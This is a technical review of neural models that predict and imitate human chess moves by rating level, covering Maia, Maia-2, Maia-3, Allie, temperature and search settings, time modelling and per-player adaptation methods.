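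The test is strict because a single small reversal between neighbouring levels counts as a failure. If the eight steps between the nine levels were independent, a 56% chance of a rise at each step would give the 1% figure (0.56⁸), and an 85% chance would give the 27% figure (0.85⁸). The steps aren't independent, but the calculation suggests that the separate models' results rise from one level to the next only slightly more often than they fall, while Maia-2's usually rise.

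A looser test counted positions where the model chose a worse move up to some rating and the best move at every rating above it. Maia-2 did this in about 22% of positions and the separate models in 17%, a smaller difference than in the stricter test. In the mate-in-one puzzle that Maia 1100 solved and Maia 1700 missed, Maia-2's probability for the mate rose from 0.22 at 1100 to 0.45 at 1900, and the mate became its top choice at 1500. On a fixed set of positions, the average quality of Maia-2's predicted moves also improved smoothly as Tang and colleagues raised the rating.

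This makes Maia-2 more useful to a teacher who wants to show a pupil what slightly stronger players would do. But a smooth prediction can be wrong. Beginners may play the right move out of habit where intermediate players consider and reject it, so the share of players who find the move would fall before rising again at higher ratings. The test doesn't compare the model's curve with how often players at each level found the move, which would require many players from every band in the same position. The best evidence that Maia-2 isn't smoothing away real differences is that it predicts moves at least as accurately as the separate models.

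Tang and colleagues also varied one player's rating while keeping the other's fixed. Changing the opponent's rating altered Maia-2's choice in up to 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% for the rating of the player to move. The best move doesn't depend on the opponent, so the opponent's rating may have an effect because people adapt their play to the opposition. The effect may also be partly due to imprecise ratings. People mostly play others of similar strength, so an opponent's rating is further evidence of the player's own strength, especially for someone with few games.

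### Maia-3 and Chessformer

Maia-3 is built on Chessformer, a design that Monroe and colleagues also used to strengthen the Leela engine. Chessformer is a transformer, a network made mainly of attention layers, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a separate item. Maia-3 receives 352 numbers for each square. Of these, 96 record which piece stood there in the current position and the previous seven, and the other 256 hold the two players' rating embeddings.

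Ordinary attention has no information about how the squares are arranged. Chessformer therefore adds a bonus to the attention scores for certain pairs of squares, and recalculates it for each position. In one example, White has a rook on c1. The ordinary attention scores pick out the important pieces, and the bonus picks out the squares a rook's move away. Together they make the rook's square attend to a black knight on c5. Replacing this bonus with a fixed one for each distance and direction lowered the small model's accuracy from 55.4% to 54.6%. To predict a move, the network scores every combination of a starting square and a destination.

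Monroe and colleagues trained Maia-3 on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. Most games come from the middle of the rating range, so they sorted the games into 22 bins by the players' average rating and sampled the bins as equally as the supply allowed. Twenty of the bins cover ratings from 600 to 2600, the range the network can target according to Maia Chess' *Human-AI Collaboration for Chess*.

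Resampling by rating does not change what a conditioned model should learn, as the mixture formula shows. It changes how many players from each band reach a position, but not the moves they play there. The correct move probabilities at each rating therefore stay the same, and the model trains on more examples from the rare levels. A network without ratings would learn a different mixture.

They tested Maia-3 on the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues had assembled for Allie:

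| Model | Parameters | Earlier positions or moves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | Yes | 56.6% |
| Allie with tree search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without tree search | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
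| Maia model closest to the player's rating | 92 million in all | Unclear | 51.6% |

GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose language model that received the game as text. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.1 points. Zhang and colleagues sampled the rating levels roughly equally, so the figures are averages over levels, not over the typical population of players, who are weaker and harder to predict. Monroe and colleagues say the test set leaves out the first ten moves of each game, but Zhang and colleagues say they dropped five, so Monroe and colleagues are probably counting White's and Black's moves separately.

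The comparison with Maia-2 may be somewhat unfair. Tang and colleagues released separate versions for rapid and blitz, and Monroe and colleagues don't specify which one they used. The rapid version would have been at a disadvantage, because an 1800 rating means something different in the two formats.

Maia-3's advantage is also larger for stronger players. It beats Allie without search by up to five points for very strong players, but by much less at low and middle ratings, where accuracy seems to level off at around 50%. Making the network larger also helped several times more with strong players than with weak ones. Monroe and colleagues explain this by separating errors caused by randomness in people's choices from errors a better model could avoid. In their view, weak play is simple to model but inconsistent, so little avoidable error remains, while strong play is more consistent but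 follows from deeper calculation, which leaves room for improvement.

The levelling-off is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it. If some of the apparent randomness comes from information the model lacks, a better network would still do little to improve predictions for weaker players, but more information about the individual could improve them a lot.

### Why game history helps

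Tang and colleagues left earlier positions out of Maia-2's input because, in theory, the current position contains everything a player needs to choose a move. They considered the effect of the game's history on human choices "anecdotally small". Leaving out the history made training faster and let the model work on puzzles, which have no preceding game.

That reasoning holds for the best move, but the game's history can help predict the move a person will play. The possible gain is the mutual information between the next move and the history, given the position and the rating. For example, two players rated 1500 can reach the same position in different games, one after three careless moves and the other after three moves spent preparing an attack.

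McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured a gain of about three points from history, and Monroe and colleagues measured a gain of 1.4 points. These results also contradict the claim that the effect is small. To keep the model usable on puzzles, Monroe and colleagues hid a random amount of the history in 5% of training cases so that the network would learn to manage without it. This lowered accuracy by less than 0.05 points.

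History explains only part of Maia-3's lead over Maia-2, since the small version without history was already two points ahead, at 54.0%. The rest probably comes from the new design and from training on the same kind of blitz games used in the test. In a forum post, *Nova*, the developer of a rival engine reports that the engine roughly matches Maia-3 using only the current position, although the test may not have used the full version of Maia-3. In the software that accompanies CSSLab's *Maia-3*, history is off by default, so anyone who runs the model without turning it on probably loses some accuracy.

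### Did the first Maia use history?

The published accounts disagree about how much game history the first Maia used. Monroe and colleagues write that it used none. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg gave it the previous 12 ply, and Tang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with both, describe the earlier models as using the six most recent positions.

The released Maia networks accept history, although they take seven earlier positions, fewer than the 12 ply in the original description. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg published one final network for each of the nine bands, so there is no separate release without history. *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the input to its Maia-based networks as 112 numbers for each square. *Maia Chess ONNX Models (Opset 15)*, a converted copy of the released files, has the same input and identifies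 it as Leela's format. According to Monroe and colleagues' description of that format, 96 of the 112 numbers record the pieces in the current position and the seven before it.

The program that ran the test determined whether Maia received any earlier positions in the comparison with Maia-3. Monroe and colleagues took the 51.6% from Zhang and colleagues, who describe Maia's input as the state of the board "without full move history information". This could mean that Zhang and colleagues gave Maia single positions, or only that Maia doesn't receive the whole game.

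If Zhang and colleagues supplied single positions, the 51.6% could be around three points too low, judging by the gain that McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured. The loss might be larger or smaller for a network trained with history but tested without it. Adding even half a point would put the nine original models ahead of Maia-2 on this test. It would also mean that part of the 5.5-point improvement between 2020 and 2026 comes from how Zhang and colleagues ran the older model.

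### Cheaper alternatives

The two larger versions of Maia-3 took between a few days and a week to train on eight high-end graphics processors. Some researchers have tried methods that need much less computing power. Skidanov, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves in Chess*, used advice from chess textbooks to write a program that tracks 16 features of a game, such as control of the centre, castling and the number of queen moves. A simple classifier then predicts a player's move from these features. The researchers report a 25% improvement over Maia, but only for openings in rapid games between intermediate players. This doesn't show how the method would do over a whole game, and the Maia team's own tests left out the first ten ply.

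The n-gram models in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, from December 2025, ran on an ordinary desktop computer. They rely only on how often short sequences of moves occurred in each skill group's games, so they don't represent the board and can predict illegal moves. A selector infers the players' skill group from their moves, not their ratings. It adds up −ln p for the moves played so far under each of the seven models and picks the model with the lowest total.

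This approach improved accuracy over the baseline by up to 6.6% for the single most likely move, and by up to 39.1% when any of the top three predictions counted as correct. But the baseline was weak because it ran all seven models and used whichever prediction had the highest probability. A model can give a move a high probability and still be wrong for the player. A harder baseline to beat would have been one n-gram model trained on all the games, or a weighted average of the seven, with more weight for the models that best fit the moves so far, as the mixture formula prescribes when the rating is unknown.

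The selector identified the skill group less accurately when it was given more moves, although a longer stretch of the game should make the group easier to identify. Its accuracy fell from 31.7% after 16 ply to 26.8% after 100, and from 43.3% to 15.3% for the strongest group. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg suspect that experts' later moves are too sophisticated, and novices' too erratic, to follow common patterns. A simpler explanation is that most sequences of moves later in the game are new to the n-gram models, so the probabilities they assign contain little information about skill.

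## Checking that the model plays at the target strength

A sparring partner for a 1500-rated player should score about half the points against 1500-rated players. Good move prediction doesn't guarantee this. Monroe and colleagues measured how well Maia-3 predicts human moves, but not the rating it earns in whole games. Playing strength also depends on how the program chooses its moves. It can always play the most probable move or sample from the model's probabilities, and either method can miss the target by hundreds of rating points.

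### Most probable move or random draw

Suppose each player in a rating band plays the right move 60% of the time and spreads the other 40% over many different mistakes. An accurate model gives the right move a probability of 60% and each mistake a few percent. A program that always plays the most probable move will therefore play the right move every time and outplay the players it learned from. This majority-vote effect may explain why several Maia models best predicted players rated slightly above their training bands.

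The vote removes errors only if players make different ones. When the most common move is an error, a program that always plays the most probable move makes that error every time. In the invented position with the poisoned pawn, for example, the program always makes the losing capture, while only six of ten players rated in the 1500s do.

Sampling, or drawing moves at random from the policy, keeps both kinds of error at their natural rate if the probabilities are right. But small faults in the probabilities can ruin a game. *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot* (Marcus, 2026) gives the example of a model that puts 95% of its probability on the right move and 5% on weird blunders. Over 40 moves, it blunders twice on average, and only 13% of its games (0.95⁴⁰) are free of blunders.

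The usual measures barely detect this fault. Moving 5% of a model's probability from plausible moves to absurd ones leaves its accuracy unchanged and raises its perplexity only by a factor of 1/0.95, for example from 3.60 to 3.79. Respectable models differ by that much, so nobody would guess from the perplexity that one of them gives away a piece in most games.

A setting called temperature (T) covers the range between the two methods. In its usual form, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, it samples from the unchanged policy. At T = 0.5, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become 78%, 20% and 2%. When T is near zero, the program almost always plays the most probable move.

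### The ratings of the first Maia bots

CSSLab put three of the original models on Lichess, where anyone could play them. The bots maia1, maia5 and maia9 had target ratings of 1100, 1500 and 1900. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) examined the ratings the bots had earned. The weakest bots seemed to outplay the people they imitated, which fits the majority-vote effect, since the bots played at low temperatures.

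The stronger bots, by contrast, played below their target strength. With each step up in the training band, the bots improved by much less than the players did. Even at a low temperature, maia9 was clearly weaker than the average player in its band, except in bullet, where players have little time to plan. Jacob and colleagues put the shortfall at hundreds of rating points.

So the bots covered a narrower range of strength than the people. Averaging out mistakes strengthens a bot less when the players it imitates make fewer of them. Much of strong players' skill also comes from calculating ahead, which a network without search has to replace with a single guess.

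### Models that outplay their training data

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues tested the majority-vote effect directly in *Transcendence* (2024). They trained three versions of their model, ChessFormer, using only Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. (This team is not the one behind Allie, and its model is unrelated to the 2026 Chessformer design.) The network has 50 million parameters and reads a game as text, one character at a time. It never receives the board, the rules or the players' ratings, and it forfeits a game if it fails to produce a legal move in five attempts.

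To estimate each version's rating, the team had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, whose Lichess ratings they had estimated from games against the Maia bots. At a temperature of 0.001, the versions with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. The version with a ceiling of 1500 did not exceed the ratings in its training data.

A short proof shows why temperature matters. Suppose k players contribute equally to the training data, and player i chooses moves with probabilities f_i. The best possible imitation of the data is the average of these policies, f̄. Let R(f) be the average quality of moves drawn from a policy f. Drawing a move from f̄ is the same as picking a player at random and letting that player choose, so:

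R(f̄) = (R(f₁) + R(f₂) + … + R(f_k)) / k ≤ the largest R(f_i)

A perfect imitator that samples at T = 1 therefore can't beat the best player in its data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues also proved that sampling at some low temperature beats the best player if and only if always playing the most probable move does. The equation is useful for imitation because it means the sampled moves are as good on average as the band's own. But it covers only single moves in a fixed set of positions, and real models have imperfect probabilities.

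Lowering the temperature helped mostly in a few positions. In 100 games against the weakest Stockfish level, lowering it from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning for the version with a ceiling of 1000 by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. This pattern makes sense if weak players often play reasonably until one serious mistake decides the game.

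Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of the 1500 version to a lack of diverse errors. They looked at positions with more than 100 recorded moves and found that players' choices varied least in the 1500 data. They think a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with added noise, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated one. Positions that recur so often come mainly from openings and endings, so the measurement misses most of the middlegame. The network may also have reached its limit, since none of the three versions got far above 1500 and all of them played without being given the board position.

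Their picture of weak players as noisy stronger ones seems to contradict Maia's evidence that 1100-rated players have typical moves of their own, but both can be partly true. Maia predicted many blunders exactly, which shows that some errors are common among players in the same rating band. ChessFormer's gain of about 450 points suggests that enough of the other errors are scattered across different moves for a vote to remove them.

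Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this removal of errors skill denoising. They distinguish it from skill selection, where a model follows whichever source is good at the task, and skill generalization, where it combines what its sources know to do something none of them could. They used simulated experts instead of chess players.

### Search that stays close to human moves

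If a model is too weak, tree search can add the calculation that strong players do, which lowering the temperature can't. But ordinary search made the first Maia 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves. Jacob and colleagues found that the effect of search on accuracy depends on how strongly the search favours the human policy.

At each step, the search weighs its estimate of how well a move turns out against a bonus for moves that the policy considers likely. The bonus for a move shrinks as the search explores it more. The share of exploration that each move receives becomes the new policy, π. This procedure approximately finds the π that maximises:

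Σ Q(a) π(a) − λ D_KL(τ ∥ π)

Here Q(a) is the estimated result after move a, and τ is the human policy. The second term contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, D_KL(τ ∥ π) = Σ τ(a) ln(τ(a)/π(a)), which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human play. For a fixed amount of search, λ rises with c_puct, the constant that scales the bonus.

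The invented position shows the effect. Suppose the estimated results are 0.2 for the losing capture, 0.5 for castling and 0.6 for the retreat, and the human policy is that of players in the 1500s:

| Weight λ | Capture | Castle | Retreat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (human policy alone) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 52% | 35% | 13% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 26% | 60% |

At λ = 1 the program blunders a little less often and still predicts the popular move. At λ = 0.1 it predicts a retreat that only one in ten of these players would choose. At that setting, its probabilities resemble the choices of the players rated in the 2200s, most of whom retreated.

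Jacob and colleagues added a search of 50 rollouts to three Maia models and varied c_puct. These are the accuracies on players in each model's own band:

| Model | No search | c_puct = 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1% | 51.2% | 51.3% | 50.8% | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4% | 52.7% | 52.9% | 52.8% | 51.9% | 50.1% |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2% | 53.6% | 54.0% | 54.3% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

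The same search can raise or lower accuracy in the same network. Maia 1900 gained up to 1.1 points, while Maia 1100 gained at most 0.2 and lost as much as 3.7. The losses in 2020 most likely occurred because the search gave too much weight to winning. Stronger players also matched a search with a smaller c_puct, as expected if they calculate more and react to smaller differences between moves. The gains were even larger when a model predicted players rated above its training band.

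Search also made the models much stronger. Some settings won more than 90% of games against Maia 1900 without search and still predicted human moves better than it did. By Elo's formula, a 90% score corresponds to a difference of about 380 points, roughly the size of maia9's shortfall. Search can therefore add enough strength, but Jacob and colleagues didn't test these versions against people, so their results don't show that any setting plays like a 1900-rated player.

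### Allie: more search where people think longer

With Allie, Zhang and colleagues took the step of testing against people. Allie predicts how long a person would think in each position, as well as the move and the result of the game. Its adaptive search sets the number of rollouts in proportion to that time:

number of rollouts = ⌊c × predicted seconds⌋

They chose c, the number of rollouts per second of predicted thinking time, so that the average was 50 rollouts per move. If the average predicted time were four seconds, c would be 12.5. An obvious recapture predicted to take one second would then get 12 rollouts, and a ten-second decision would get 125.

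They tested this version, three other versions of Allie and the original Maia models in 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess. They sorted the opponents into groups 200 points wide, estimated each system's rating from its results in each group, and compared it with the opponents' average rating:

| System | Average gap | Largest gap | Rating against 1100s | Rating against 2500s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
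| Closest Maia model | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampled moves | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie set to 2500, most probable move | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, 50 rollouts for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

An average gap of 49 points is small. A program 49 points stronger than its opponent would score 57% on average instead of 50%, and one 95 points stronger would score 63%. Part of the gap is due to chance. If the games were spread evenly over the five systems and eight rating groups, each combination would have about 190 games, and its rating would have a margin of error of about 50 points. Even a perfectly matched program would then show an average gap of about 20 points.

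Almost all the benefit of adaptive search came against the strongest players. Without search, Allie scored only 11.1% against players above 2400. Against 1100-rated players, Allie was closer to the target strength when it sampled its moves without search. With adaptive search, it played nearly 100 rating points too well. A program for beginners may therefore work better without search.

Maia's rating of 2138 against the 2500s is hard to reconcile with the finding that maia9 was weaker than 1900-rated players. Maia scored 12.5% against players above 2400, and a rating based on such one-sided games can differ from one based on games between equals. People may also have played differently against a bot. Measured strength therefore depends on the opponents, and a test against engines alone, like ChessFormer's, may not show how strong a model is against people.

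Both kinds of search raised Allie's move-matching accuracy by 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues used AlphaZero's search settings, so careful tuning of c_puct can't fully explain why search didn't hurt accuracy. Allie's estimates of who will win come from the results of human games and take the players' ratings into account. The test also included much stronger players than the first Maia test, and adaptive search improved prediction only for ratings of about 2300 and above.

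The two searches predicted moves with the same accuracy, but the adaptive one performed 210 points better against 2500-rated players, a difference that measuring move prediction alone would have missed.

Several players complained that Allie blundered late in the game, even though its predictions were most accurate at that stage. Players knew they were facing a bot, which may have affected their opinions. But an occasional absurd move would also lead to such complaints, even if most predictions were accurate.

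### Time pressure and thinking time

A player's strength changes during a game as the clock runs down. The first Allie received the time control but not the time remaining, so its choice of moves couldn't reflect this change. Dziwniel and Lu trained two nearly identical models, one of which received the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of the last eight ply. The model without this information played a little too weakly when people had plenty of time and too strongly when they had less than 5% of it left. In that final stretch, it lost 14.9 fewer centipawns per move than people did, while the model with the clock information came within 1.4 centipawns of them.

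They then changed only the clock inputs. In positions from actual time trouble, the model's blunder rate fell from 11.4% to 9.0% when it received inputs typical of an unhurried player. The higher rate therefore came partly from the clock inputs, not only from the kind of position that arises late in a game.

Kumar S found that the time control and clock together raised the accuracy of Otter, a model of rapid games, by 2.4 points beyond what game history provided, with gains at every rating level. Dziwniel and Lu found an overall gain of only 0.7 points from their clock inputs, probably because their model was more accurate to begin with and had less room to improve.

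A convincing opponent also has to spend a believable amount of time over each move. Allie's predicted thinking times correlated with people's actual times at 0.70, but tended to be shorter. Players noticed that it sometimes paused for a long time when only one move was reasonable. Like most such models, Allie predicts one time for the position, regardless of which move it then plays.

Dziwniel and Lu instead predict a separate time for each possible move, so a recapture can be quick and a sacrifice slow in the same position. Their average error was 2.33 seconds when the model used the move the person played, and 2.43 when it averaged over the possible moves. Including the clock as an input made a much bigger difference. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average, while the model with the clock predicted 1.3 seconds and the one without it predicted 3.1. Taking 3.1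 seconds per move in a time scramble would look odd and could lose the game on time.

The check also covers whether the model resigns when a person would. Allie resigned in 86% of the positions where a person had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the person had played on.

### Three models in October 2026

Marcus compared three recent models, Maia-3, Allie 2.0 and his own Chessbook-1, on Lichess games from September 2026, which none of them had trained on. He has a commercial interest in the outcome because Chessbook-1 plays the training games on his site, Chessbook. ippolito-cmu's *Allie the Chess Bot*, the code page for the original Allie, recommends version 2 for its "significantly better performance", greater speed and support for all time controls, but gives no figures.

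On 28,000 blitz positions without time scrambles, the three models were almost equally accurate. The grades in the lower rows are Marcus' own, out of 100:

| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 199 million | 79 million | 5.6 billion |
| Accuracy on blitz | 57.3% | 57.3% | 57.5% |
| Perplexity on blitz | 3.66 | 3.62 | 3.58 |
| Playing at the right strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
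| Play in time scrambles | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | No such feature | 73 |

Chessbook-1 has the worst perplexity and the best grade for strength, while Allie 2.0 has the reverse. According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too well at low ratings, as the first Maia did, and Allie 2.0 misses its target strength at very low and very high ratings. Allie 2.0 still predicts thinking time without considering the move.

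Some of this has outside support. Dziwniel and Lu measured 57.5% for Maia-3 on blitz games from May 2026, again without time scrambles. Their own large model was 0.4 points better on those positions, but 4.9 points better when players had less than 5% of their time left. It lost 4.3 of those 4.9 points when they gave it clock inputs from other positions. Maia-3's weakness in time trouble is therefore well established, and it is unsurprising because the training data leaves out such positions.

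The grades for strength have no comparable check. Chessbook-1's lead on them was reported by Marcus, whose product it is. The grades also can't be compared with the first Allie's 49-point gap, which is measured in rating points and depended on adaptive search.

### A checklist

Someone who builds such a model can check four things, using the same temperature and search settings that the finished program will use:

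1. Moves: measure accuracy and perplexity on games played after the training data ends, in the intended format and rating band. Include time scrambles if the program will have to play them.
2. Errors: let the program choose moves in positions from real games, and compare its blunder rate with that of the people who faced them. Do this separately for different amounts of remaining time, and look through the worst blunders for any that no person would make.
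3. Strength: play whole games against people at several rating levels. With a score near 50%, 100 games give a rating with a margin of error of about 70 points, and reducing the margin to 25 takes about 750 games at each level. Frequent draws lower these numbers somewhat.
4. Timing: compare the program's thinking times with people's, separately for obvious moves, hard decisions and the last seconds on the clock. Check as well that it resigns when people would.

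## Adapting a model to a single player

Two players with the same rating can have different habits, but a model of their rating band makes the same predictions for both. Researchers adapt an individual model to predict a particular player. How much this can help depends on why players in a band choose different moves. In the invented position, six of the ten players in the 1500s captured the pawn, three castled and one retreated. If each of them would capture 60% of the time, castle 30% and retreat 10%, it makes no difference who is playing. If six of them always capture, three always castle and one always retreats, models adapted to each player can predict every move.

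The most that a player's identity can take off the cross-entropy is the mutual information between the move and the player, given the position and the rating:

I(move; player | position, rating) = H(move | position, rating) − H(move | position, rating, player)

If all ten players are alike, this is zero. If each player always repeats their own choice, it is 0.898, and the best possible perplexity falls from 2.45 to 1. Real positions recur too rarely for researchers to measure this directly, so they train a model on one person's games and check whether it predicts that person's other games better than a model of the rating band does.

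### Transfer Maia: retraining the whole network

In 2022, McIlroy-Young and colleagues adapted models to 400 individual Lichess players. They had expected individual differences to be too faint for such models to do much better than Maia. Their method, Transfer Maia, uses fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specific set of data.

The researchers used blitz games from 2013 to 2020 and selected players with a mean rating between 1000 and 2000, a stable rating and an account more than a year old. They excluded bots, titled players and accounts that showed signs of manipulation, such as playing White unusually often. The 400 players in the main test had at least 20,000 games each. They chose the training settings using a separate group of 96 players.

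For each player, the researchers randomly assigned 80% of the games to training, 10% to validation (checks during development) and 10% to testing. They also held out every game from December 2020, about a year after the typical training game. Accuracy on these later games was 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points higher than on the ordinary test games, so the models had not gone out of date.

Every individual model started as a copy of Maia 1900. Training updated all its layers, because freezing some of them lowered accuracy. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, started at 0.0001; rates ten times higher or lower gave worse results. Training ran for 30,000 steps, and the learning rate dropped to a tenth of its previous value at steps 15,000, 20,000 and 25,000. Training each model took 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

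The rating of the starting model hardly mattered. Maia 1500 and Maia 1900 gave similar accuracy after fine-tuning, even though Maia 1500 is better at predicting a 1500-rated player before it. This is probably because the nine Maia models share much of their policy, and thousands of games provide plenty of evidence about a player's level. Starting from random weights was much worse, so the network needs its general knowledge of human play. The comparison covered only ten players, all with more than 40,000 games, and the choice of starting model could matter more for someone with few games.

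### How many games fine-tuning needs

The next table compares Transfer Maia with the Maia model nearest to each player's rating. The first three rows come from random samples of 40 players.

| Player's games (at least) | Median games used for training | Nearest Maia | Transfer Maia | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,176 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
| 5,000 | 2,432 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
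| 10,000 | 5,081 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 7,587 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 10,292 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 13,116 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

Judging by the median training set sizes, fine-tuning started to help somewhere between about 1,200 and 2,400 games. Later papers often cite 5,000 games as the minimum for this method, but most of the training sets were much smaller than the group labels suggest, for reasons that McIlroy-Young and colleagues don't explain.

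They suspect that the loss in the smallest group came from overfitting, which happens when a network memorises its training examples, including accidental choices, instead of learning habits that carry over to new games. A rough calculation supports this. Their 30,000 training steps draw about 7.5 million positions. At 40 positions per game, 1,176 games contain about 47,000 positions, so training uses each one about 160 times, compared with about 14 times in the largest group.

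The researchers had also chosen the training settings using players with at least 10,000 games. With fewer training steps, the model for a player with 1,000 games might not have lost accuracy. The result therefore shows that these settings fail with 1,000 games, but not that 1,000 games contain too little information about a player.

### Memorised openings and personal mistakes

The individual models do more than memorise openings. Most players repeat a few favourites, and this test removed only part of that repetition by leaving out the first ten ply. McIlroy-Young and colleagues therefore separated the test positions that also occurred in the player's training games from those that did not. The familiar positions were easier to predict, but Transfer Maia also beat the nearest Maia on new positions throughout the game. By ply 20, fewer than 10% of positions had occurred in training, and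 by ply 30 almost none had.

Recalling exact positions therefore can't explain most of the gain. A weaker objection is that someone who always plays the same opening keeps reaching similar middlegames, and the model may learn that player's usual plans there. But those plans are arguably part of what an individual model should learn.

Transfer Maia was also more accurate at every level of move quality, from the best moves to serious blunders, which could help a teacher. If the individual model gives a blunder a much higher probability than Maia 1900 does, the mistake is predictable for this player but less common among others. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest practising such positions because a mistake that other players make less often should be fixable, but they did not test the idea on pupils.

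Their paper also reports lower perplexity after fine-tuning. But one of its values is 0.92, and perplexity as usually defined cannot be below 1, so the paper's perplexities are on a different scale from those in other papers.

### Maia4All: one embedding per player

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take a typical person about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Maia4All, a method for players with fewer games. It builds on Maia-2 and, in three stages, replaces the embeddings for the eleven rating groups with one for each player.

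The first stage teaches the network to respond to individuals. Tang and colleagues chose the 100 most active players in each rating group as prototypes, 1,100 in all, and used up to about 2,500 games per player from 2023. Each prototype starts with a copy of its group's embedding. Training then adjusts the prototypes' embeddings, E, and the rest of the network, φ, to minimise the cross-entropy:

L(φ, E) = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_{p ∈ P_i} ln P(a_p | p, e_i, φ)

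P_i is the set of positions in which player i moved, a_p is the move played in position p, e_i is the player's embedding and N is the total number of positions. Prototypes spread evenly across levels gave higher accuracy than prototypes chosen only from weak, only from middling or only from strong players.

The second stage gives a new player a starting embedding. A separate network estimates from the player's recorded moves which prototypes the player most resembles, and the starting embedding is a weighted average of those prototypes' embeddings. Tang's team reasoned that a few games can be enough for this step because picking similar players from a fixed list is easier than predicting moves.

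In the last stage, training adjusts only the new player's embedding, e_u, and leaves the network as the first stage left it, φ′:

L(e_u) = −(1/|P_u|) Σ_{p ∈ P_u} ln P(a_p | p, e_u, φ′)

Adjusting only the embedding's 128 numbers leaves much less room for overfitting than adjusting a whole network, as Transfer Maia does. When Tang and colleagues let training change the rest of the network too, accuracy fell by about 0.3 points with 20 games and rose by about the same amount with 500.

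They tested the method on 110 players who were not prototypes. It learned from each player's first games of 2023 and predicted moves in the last 2,048 positions of the year. The table shows how accuracy changes as the stages are added:

| Model | 20 games | 500 games |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest Maia | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Maia-2 | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Maia-2 with a tuned player embedding | 51.9% | 52.0% |
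| The same, after training on prototypes | 52.5% | 53.1% |
| The same, starting from matched prototypes (full Maia4All) | 53.2% | 53.7% |

With 20 games, tuning an embedding in the ordinary Maia-2 adds 0.4 points, training on prototypes adds 0.6 and matching adds 0.7. With 500 games, prototype training adds 1.1 points and matching adds 0.6, since a good starting point matters less when there are more games to learn from.

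Matching helps little without the final tuning. The matched embedding alone reached 51.7% with 20 games, barely above Maia-2. The old group embeddings did even worse in the retrained network, at 50.1%, presumably because they no longer fitted it.

Tang and colleagues describe Maia4All as 250 times more data-efficient than Transfer Maia because it achieved about the same improvement with 20 games as Transfer Maia did with 5,000. But the median training set in the 5,000-game group was 2,432 games, so the factor is closer to 120.

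Part of the gain may come from extra training rather than from modelling individuals, because the prototype stage also trains the network on more blitz games from 2023, the year of the test. A fairer baseline would have been Maia-2 with the same extra training but with embeddings for rating groups only. The researchers also tested the model on active players whose later games they hid from it. People who really have played only 20 games may be improving quickly, which would make them harder to predict from their first games.

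### Style vectors: one model for 47,864 players

Models of thousands of players can also share most of their training. In *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025) trained one chess model for 47,864 players on 244 million blitz games. Its base is a larger version of Maia with 15.7 million parameters. Each player has a style vector, a list of 256 numbers that changes how the network processes the position.

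The method adds small adapters to some of the network's layers. If such a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, the adapted layer computes:

h = (W + A Bᵀ) x

A and B are narrow matrices, so A Bᵀ needs far fewer numbers than a full replacement for W. All players share a stock of 32 adapters, and a player's own A is a weighted average of the 32 shared ones:

A_player = α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + … + α₃₂A₃₂

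The same applies to B. The style vector sets the weights α. The model divides each matrix into eight parts and mixes each part separately, which gives 32 × 8 = 256 numbers per player. Two players with similar habits can use nearly the same mixture, so each benefits from the other's games.

The style vectors raised average accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%, and individual players' accuracy ranged from 45% to 69%. But the base model doesn't receive ratings, so some of the 4.6-point gain comes from information about the player's level that a model like Maia-2 would already get from the rating. The comparison with individually fine-tuned models is more informative, and the shared model came within 1% of their accuracy over a wide range of game counts. It took 12 to 13 seconds of computing per player instead of 20 minutes.

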